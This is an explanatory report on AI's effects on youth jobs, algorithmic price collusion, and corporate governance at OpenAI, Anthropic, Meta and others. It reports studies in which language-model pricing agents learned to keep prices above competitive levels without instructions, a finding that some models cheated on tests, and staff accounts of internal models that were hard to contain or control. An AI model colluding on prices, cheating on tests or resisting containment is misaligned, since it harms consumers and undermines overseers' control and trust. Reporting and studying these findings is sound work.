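Some studies that found little change measured AI use directly. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Their 2025 paper ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%, but their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were common. Meng and Chen note that a later version found no decline among young workers that was specific to workplaces using AI. Denmark's employment rules differ from those in the US, so American employers could be responding differently to AI.

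| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Dominski and colleagues | US household survey to June 2026 | Occupations where exposure rose more or less | Under-30s down 8% per standard deviation; no significant change overall |
| Meng and Chen | US employer records to end of 2025 | Young and older workers in exposed and other industries | 16% relative decline, similar to two earlier downturns |
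| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and official records to 2024 | Workers whose workplaces did or did not adopt chatbots | No average effect above 1% on earnings or hours |

AI has probably reduced opportunities for some young Americans, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence is also of little use for judging layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but that young workers were leaving those jobs at a lower rate than before. Challenger's count of announced job cuts would miss most of the effect these studies measure, because an employer that never advertises a junior post has no cut to announce.

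### Checking a company's explanation

A chief executive who says that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better prepared for the future than one who admits to hiring too many people. In February 2026 Block, a payments company, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, attributed the cuts to AI tools, and the shares rose by more than 20%. When critics pointed out how fast Block had grown during the pandemic, Dorsey conceded that it had overhired. Companies that sell AI have a further reason to attribute layoffs to it, because doing so advertises their products.

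Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation was a reason. About 160 companies filed in nearly a year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none ticked it. A company may leave the box blank because it fears bad publicity, so the forms do not prove that AI played no part. But a company that credits AI when it talks to investors and leaves it off an official form should have to explain the difference.

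Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 clerks, who process 100,000 claims a month. It dismisses 200 of them and credits AI. The remaining clerks would still handle 100 claims each whether software now settles 20,000 claims a month or the insurer has lost a fifth of its business. The payroll would be the same in both cases, and only a record of what the software did would distinguish them.

Meng and Chen want data on hiring, replacement and departures at individual employers, linked to AI use measured before the decision to cut. A company that dismissed people before installing the AI software was at best acting on a forecast. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a simpler test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which requires a company's plan to name the work that AI changes.

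Later hiring can also show that a claim about AI replacing workers was false or premature. Klarna, a Swedish lender, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive acknowledged that the focus on cost had lowered quality. The assistant did answer customers, but the claim overstated how completely it could replace human agents. A company that rehires for the same posts in a country with lower wages would have even less justification for blaming AI for the layoffs.

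### How software can raise prices without an agreement

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices, but each can legally keep its prices high because it sees that a price war would hurt them all. Economists call this tacit collusion. Software may make it easier by reacting faster to rivals' price changes.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $150 an hour at a high price and $100 at a competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $220 an hour until its rival responds. If the rival's manager checks prices once a day, undercutting brings in an extra $70 an hour for 24 hours, or $1,680. If software responds within five minutes, undercutting brings in about $6, and then both stations are stuck at the lower price, so neither has a good reason to undercut the other.

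*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could learn to collude on its own. It used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each one is. In the main simulation, two programs acted as sellers, choosing among 15 prices and remembering only what both had charged in the previous period. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

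To measure the result, the researchers compared average profit ($\bar{\pi}$) with what each seller would earn under competition ($\pi^N$) and if the two acted as a single monopolist ($\pi^M$):

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how they learned.

High profits alone might have meant that the programs were bad at competing, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without a memory, which could not retaliate, set nearly competitive prices.

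The experiment's weakness is that, with typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour.

Language models remove that obstacle because they already contain some information about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pairs of GPT-4 agents plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Small changes in wording strongly affected prices. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more than when they repeated that profit came first, but they were still above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. A newer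 model, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly.

Later experiments showed that this collusion breaks down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues found that two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but only 7% when one agent had less data than the other. The increase was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five, so adding a single competitor does not guarantee lower prices.

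A seller decides what information its pricing agent gets and how often the agent changes prices, and these settings may matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they were given the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices.

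### German petrol stations

All of those markets were simulated. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real one, the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices much more often or responding to rivals much faster.

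Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station expecting higher profits might be more willing to pay for it. The researchers therefore used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software to predict whether the station itself had, since a decision at headquarters has little to do with conditions in one town.

The main outcome was the station's margin, the difference between what it charges for petrol and what it pays for it. The percentages below come from the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, who report the same pattern in the published version.

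| Local market | Who adopted the software | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No significant change |
| Two stations | One of them | No significant change |
| Two stations | Both | Up 28% |

Across all stations with a local competitor, adoption raised margins by about 9%. If a station normally keeps 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in its margin adds about 2 cents to the pump price.

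The study comes close to the first comparison in the two-way test because it compares the effects of similar software in markets with different structures. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, stations with no local rival should have benefited too. They did not, presumably because they were already charging about as much as their customers would pay. Market structure alone does not explain the increase either, since towns with two stations had lower margins before both adopted the software. Margins rose only where competing stations both used it.

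A simple monopoly explanation does not fit this result well, because the harm appeared only where there was some competition left to lose. The market-pressure explanation fits no better, because the stations earned more by competing less. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. This remains an inference, because the researchers could not inspect the software. Some rival stations may also have bought the same product, which might have made their prices easier to coordinate.

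### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

The best-known legal case about pricing software concerned RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommended rents for flats to large American landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them. They also said RealPage held about 80% of the market for such software and accused it of monopolising that market. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did.

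White House economists estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month. That figure depends on a model of what rents would otherwise have been, and a housing shortage was raising rents in many of the same cities.

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. It promised to stop using competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on confidential data at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that had discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords and other companies agreed to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest landlord.

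Keppo and colleagues see their finding about unequal data as support for the government's theory that shared information helps sellers coordinate. Their setup doesn't fully match the settlement, because they took data away from one seller, while the settlement restricts what the software can use for every landlord.

Founder control has little to do with the RealPage case. RealPage's founder ran the company until the private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2021, and the software worked much the same way under both. The concentration that mattered was in information, since one company held the confidential data of many competing landlords, none of whom owned most of the flats.

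Rivals have used shared systems like this without any AI. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight American airlines, alleging that they used a common fare database to propose price increases to one another and withdrew them if the others did not follow. The airlines settled and agreed to stop announcing most fare increases in advance. Existing law could deal with both cases because the companies had knowingly joined a common system, an arrangement the government could challenge. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations shared nothing except their prices. If two petrol stations bought separate programs that learned to keep prices high in the same way, their customers would pay more, but a court might find no agreement between the stations.

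## AI companies designed to resist owners and investors

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave power over their boards to a body that is supposed to put safety before profit. If a company's harms depend mainly on who controls it, these two should behave better than rivals with ordinary shareholders or a dominant founder. But their founders already worried about AI when they chose these structures, so any good behaviour may come from the founders' convictions rather than the rules.

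### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

In 2023 a non-profit board governed OpenAI, and investors had no vote on its members. On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman had no special voting shares and no direct stake in the company, so he was formally far easier to remove than Zuckerberg. He returned four days later, after nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered them jobs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

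Besides loyalty, the employees had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and those shares would have lost much of their value if it had fallen apart.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. It found that the board was entitled to fire Altman but his conduct did not require it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against him, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times. OpenAI's new chairman cited the review in response. If Toner is right, trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors cannot oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

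According to the founder-control explanation, leaders are hard to fire because they control shareholder votes. Altman had no such votes at OpenAI, but he was still almost impossible to fire because the company depended on staff who would follow him and on an investor ready to hire them.

### OpenAI after the conversion

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, as OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general. On safety matters, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

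The same agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power may be easier to use than the board's power to fire the chief executive, which it tried to use in 2023. Staff and investors would have less reason to revolt over one delayed model.

According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem in time and be willing to overrule him.

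It is harder to ensure that the foundation is willing to use its powers. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill thought it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's own holding was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the charity $1.3 billion. Even a director with no interest in getting rich might hesitate to give up that much charitable spending.

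OpenAI has reduced the overlap between its foundation's board and its business's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote.

Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charity's purpose, and later asked the court to block the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The conditions that now bind the company came from state attorneys general, who have authority over charities and, unlike Musk, have no rival AI company.

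### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders got a majority of the votes only when the company went public in November 2026. Its leaders had never held extra votes before, and the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to choose one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three seats, which is enough to fill them.

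Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the seven founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four can control it. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

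The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Four of the five positions were filled in late 2026, by the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped select the original trustees, who included Christiano. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

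The trust's majority of four seats out of seven on the board is also less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a board committee can refuse the trust's choice of director for one of those four seats, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to a staff vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. If the staff sided with the founders, the trust could count on only three directors. This is presumably why Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

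An empty seat can have the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the directors chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it was designed to hold, with three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

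Changing the structure requires the agreement of several parties. Before the public offering, for example, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But the rules for changing or dissolving the trust itself are probably in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October. loops argued that a company claiming to act for humanity should let the public read the agreement.

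The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described, but only through the directors it picks. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trust receives advance notice of some important actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors a chance to object. Frazier found nothing explicit in the prospectus about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

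| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it chooses | All | Four of seven, one of them open to a staff vote |
| Who chooses its members | Existing members | Existing members |
| Its financial stake in the company | About 26% | None |
| Who normally decides a release | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Chief executive and a safety officer, under the 2024 policy |
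| Express power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |

OpenAI's foundation has more legal power than Anthropic's trust but also more to lose by using it.

### The same power at Meta and Anthropic

Anthropic defends its founders' votes as a protection for the public. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its decisions may hurt the share price. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) gives two examples of restraint that ordinary shareholders might have resisted. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and it has chosen not to build image or video generators.

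Critics of Meta object to almost exactly this power, because it let Zuckerberg overrule staff on cosmetic surgery filters without risking his job. Someone can consistently trust one founder and not another, but their argument then depends on the founders' characters, and the voting rules do not guarantee good character.

Anthropic's arrangement looks worse than Meta's by the standard that critics apply to Zuckerberg's 13% stake. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company on the share counts that Lichtenberg reports, or 12.6% according to 24/7 Wall St. On the lower figure, they would own about 2% after giving away the 80% they have pledged. A mistake that cost Anthropic $10 billion would then cost them about $200 million, while a loss of the same size at Meta would cost Zuckerberg $1.3 billion. The founders might care about the charities' losses too, which would narrow the gap.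 Anthropic also has checks that Meta lacks. At least four founders have to agree, and the trust fills most of the board, whereas Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board by himself.

The timing weakens the defence too. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months before its founders had any extra votes, so they evidently did not need those votes to be cautious. Their supporters could answer that a private company can choose patient investors, while a public one cannot control who buys its stock. That may well be right, but Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks. The decision not to build image generators is also ambiguous. It spares Anthropic a scandal like Grok's, but the company says it did so to save computing power for research and safety, and a business that sells mainly to programmers and companies may not have given up much.

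Voting control also does not remove pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow AI development on its own, because it thinks a slowdown would be useless unless the whole industry joined. The prospectus also presents using AI to speed up AI research as necessary to keep up with rivals. If a company behaves this way when its investors cannot force it to, investors were not the main source of the pressure.

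### Who can enforce a public benefit

Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, calls AI companies' use of public benefit status a successful form of "ethics-washing". In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) objects that their stated purposes are too vague to rule anything out. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, does not require public benefit companies to set measurable goals or have an independent assessment. They must report to shareholders on their public benefit every two years, but they don't have to publish the report.

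Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a chatbot who owns no stock cannot sue on this ground. Delaware also requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the company between them or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of its stock if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic went public, 2% would have been $30 billion. Listing made a lawsuit much easier to bring, because $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. But courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest.

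Marquis's main example of failure was Musk's xAI, which he criticised for building a polluting supercomputer near a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis and for a chatbot that praised Hitler. He described xAI as a public benefit corporation in July 2025, but a month later CNBC reported that it had dropped that status by May 2024. The example therefore doesn't show public benefit status failing to restrain a company that had it. It may be worse for defenders of the model that xAI gave up the status without even specialists noticing.

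Defenders of public benefit status make a more modest claim than the one Marquis attacks. They say it lets directors choose safety over profit without losing a lawsuit to investors, which is useful if the directors already want to. Anthropic agrees with much of the criticism. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it concedes that the status does not make directors accountable to the public or give them the right incentives, and says it created the trust for that reason.

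OpenAI's promises have a stronger enforcer than Anthropic's, because California's attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks its agreement. Anthropic was never a charity and has no comparable agreement. Its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it is hard to see which member of the public could complain if they neglected that purpose.

### Safety ratings and ownership

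If these structures work, the companies that have them should behave differently in ways outsiders can see. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, covering subjects such as testing, current harms and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. They used public documents and companies' answers to a survey. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored several of the same companies on risk management in July 2025.

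| Developer | Who held power over the board in 2025 | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and shareholders, with no extra votes for founders | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Non-profit | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | C | 20% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D | 22% |
| xAI | Elon Musk | D | 18% |

The two companies with unusual legal structures ranked highest on both lists, as the governance explanation predicts. But the institute gives credit for a company's legal structure, so part of the correlation is built into the grades. It also rewards disclosure, though a company can publish a good policy and follow it badly. Google does not fit the explanation neatly. Its founders have a majority of the votes, yet the institute placed it much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, while SaferAI placed it slightly below Meta.

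Alibaba is also designed to resist outside investors, as a partnership of its senior managers can nominate most of its directors, but it received a D−, the lowest grade of the eight companies. Insulation from investors is evidently not enough without a commitment to safety. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control, even though the founders of the best-graded companies say this is the subject they care about most.

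Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which could make a reader suspicious of Anthropic's grade. But Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company got a D. The outside panel sets the grades, though the institute chooses the panel and the questions.

Anthropic received its C+ before the trust could elect four of the company's seven directors, and nearly a year before the founders had their special share. So the grade is better evidence about the people who run Anthropic than about its current structure.

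In tests of model behavior, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated far less than Google's but guessed far more often when they did not know an answer.

### Staff who have lost confidence

In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report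 Leader Resigns* (2026).

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

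Similar complaints at two companies with different structures suggest a cause that the companies share, either the race between them or the difficulty of controlling the models. Both companies attract people who worry about AI, so they probably hear more objections than a company that never hired such people. If either company withholds a model because it is dangerous, that would count in favour of its governance. A better test will be whether the company still withholds the model if a rival releases a comparable one first.

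### Giving workers a veto

Some critics would rather give power to the people who build the models than to trustees or founders. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) argues that regulators will always know less about new AI than the companies do, and learn it later, so the check on companies has to come from inside them. Ferreras proposes a second chamber, elected by the workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would appoint top management together, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions.

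This goes further than Germany's system, in which workers elect half of the supervisory board at large companies but the chair, who comes from the shareholders' side, has the deciding vote. It also goes much further than whistleblower protection, which Ferreras thinks is inadequate because companies can pay departing employees to stay quiet. She quotes a 2024 letter from AI workers who doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. The workers themselves concluded that governments should oversee the companies, and that employees should be free to speak publicly in the meantime.

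The obvious objection to a workers' chamber is that OpenAI's staff, during the company's crisis, used their collective power to bring back the chief executive and push out the directors who had tried to hold him to account. Employees who own valuable stock have some of the same incentives as investors. Most staff at both companies did not sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, so a workers' chamber might not have voted for a slowdown either.

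The group of employees who vote can also change. In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading developers. If they do, the remaining workers will be less likely to use a veto for safety. Anthropic is already trying employee voting on a small scale. Its employees may have the final say on one of the trust's directors, but only if a committee that includes one of the founders decides to ask them.

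## Remedies that change who controls firms and how they compete

A workers' chamber would give employees some of the power that shareholders now hold. Most other corporate law reforms would move power from founders to the other shareholders. These reforms depend on the founder-control explanation, so they can reduce a harm only if those shareholders, or directors who fear them, would have decided differently from the founders.

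### Equal votes and votes that expire

Under a rule of one share, one vote, Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes would fall from about 61% to about 13%, and other shareholders could elect a board without him. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list most companies with unequal voting rights for about 60 years, until competition from other exchanges led it to relent in the 1980s. In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule to stop listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights, but a federal court struck the rule down in 1990. The exchanges later adopted similar rules, which still let a founder take a company public with extra votes already in place.

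In Meta's 2026 votes, most shareholders other than the founder supported equal voting, but they also opposed every proposal about harm to users or the wider public. Equal voting would therefore probably restrain a founder who wastes money on personal projects, but do little about a harmful but profitable product.

A sunset clause, which ends extra voting rights after a set time or event, is a compromise: a founder may need protection while testing a new idea, but not for life. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, recommends a limit of seven years. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), by Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, offers some support for that limit. It reports that seven or more years after going public, companies with permanent extra votes traded at a substantial discount to those whose extra votes were due to expire.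 Founders choose whether to accept a sunset clause, so part of the discount may reflect differences between founders who accept one and those who refuse. The comparison also measures value to investors, not harm to the public.

Facebook went public in May 2012, so a seven-year sunset clause would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in May 2019. Without one, Gerut reports, his share of the votes rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, partly because Meta's purchases of its own shares offset the new shares it issued. A sunset clause is much easier to adopt before a company goes public than afterwards, when a founder with most of the votes can refuse it, as Zuckerberg did in 2026.

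### A separate vote for independent shareholders

Another reform lets founders keep their extra votes but requires that a majority of independent shareholders also approve certain decisions. Libbey wants a consistent requirement of this kind. It would have blocked the non-voting shares that Google's founders proposed in 2012 and Zuckerberg proposed in 2016, because most of the other shareholders voted against both plans.

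Britain applied the idea to board elections in 2014. Companies in its strictest listing category that had a controlling shareholder had to win separate approval from the other shareholders for each independent director. If those shareholders refused, the company could hold a second vote of all shareholders after 90 days. If a similar rule had covered John Elkann's seat on Meta's board in 2026, he would probably have lost the first vote, since most of the votes outside Class B seem to have opposed him.

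Directors who need the other shareholders' approval may find it easier to question a founder. But a veto works best against new proposals, such as a change in share structure, and would not make a company repair a product already on the market.

### When directors ignore a warning

Delaware also imposes a duty of oversight on directors, which came from a 1996 ruling about the health-care company Caremark. Carelessness alone does not breach it, but directors do if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious legal risks, or knowingly ignore the warnings from such a system. After contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court in 2019 let a claim proceed against the company's directors because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. In 2023 a lower Delaware court held that senior executives owe a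 duty of oversight too.

This remedy assumes that accountability is too weak, no matter who holds the votes. A shareholder with a small stake can sue the directors on the company's behalf, and a founder cannot stop the lawsuit simply by outvoting that shareholder.

The privacy case against Meta's directors was the first of these claims to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). In 2012 Facebook agreed with the FTC to get users' permission before sharing their data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on about 87 million users, and the FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop the violations. According to Claims Journal (2025), they also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, and they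 sought at least $7 billion.

The first lawsuit was filed in April 2018, and the trial opened in July 2025. The next morning, before Zuckerberg had testified, the two sides agreed to settle for $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders wanted. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay. The money goes to Meta, not to the users whose data leaked, and the shareholders' lawyers could ask for up to 30% of it, which would leave the company $133 million. A director who foresaw this outcome would have had little financial reason to act on the warnings.

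The lawsuit may have had more effect in other ways. According to PPC Land's *meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*, the plaintiffs obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses. Meta acknowledged that the case was a significant factor in appointing several new independent directors. It also agreed to change how the board oversees privacy, though the details are confidential.

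Under the duty of oversight, directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even at a profit, but courts usually treat harmful practices that are legal as ordinary business decisions. This duty therefore becomes more useful as the laws that protect users improve. Libbey reports that another shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders in November 2026 for allegedly failing to address risks to children. That shareholder can point to the settlement over teenagers' mental health as an obvious loss to the company.

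### Delaware, Texas and the SEC

American law has recently become more favourable to founders. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, recounts how Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to register their companies elsewhere. Before the change, courts generally deferred to a deal that personally benefited a controlling shareholder only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders had approved it. Now approval from either is enough for most such deals, though taking a company private still requires both.

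A committee approved Meta's plan for non-voting shares, but Meta held no separate vote on it. Under the old rules, Meta would have had a stronger reason to hold one. The new rules also make the committee's independence more important, and the plaintiffs dispute that independence. Dina reports that they claim one of its three members, Tony Xu, gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the wealth tax that Zuckerberg was worried about.

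Delaware also narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can inspect before they sue. In the privacy case, shareholders used their inspection right to obtain nearly 34,000 pages. A shareholder investigating a board today can usually get minutes and board papers, but emails are much harder to get and are often better evidence that a director ignored a warning. Supporters of the changes say that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable and that many shareholder lawsuits mainly benefited lawyers.

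Musk moved the incorporation of SpaceX and Tesla to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package. Texas has since allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a move from Delaware to Texas in November 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz chose Nevada and is encouraging others to follow, according to Renta. A state that gives outside shareholders more power may lose companies if they can incorporate elsewhere.

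A federal rule would avoid that problem, but the SEC is withdrawing from this area as well. In September 2026 it proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which determines when a company must include shareholders' proposals in its proxy materials for a vote. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* notes that no state currently requires companies to publish such proposals, and that more than a dozen state treasurers signed a letter of protest. McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) reports that shareholder advocates were lobbying Congress in December to oppose the change.

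At Meta, abolishing the rule would change few voting results, since Zuckerberg can already defeat any proposal. But it could end the votes that show how much the other shareholders disagree with him. Abolishing the rule would matter more at a company such as Amazon, where no founder controls the vote.

### What courts have ordered Google to do

The monopoly explanation supports remedies that give customers alternatives. A break-up divides one company into several. Data sharing gives rivals some of the information that helped the leading company stay ahead. Interoperability lets users of rival services reach each other, so someone could leave Instagram and keep in touch with friends who stay.

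US authorities have asked courts to break up Google twice and Meta once, and lost each time. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* adds that trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In September 2025 Judge Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser. But he banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, and ordered the company to share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified rivals. Google can still pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

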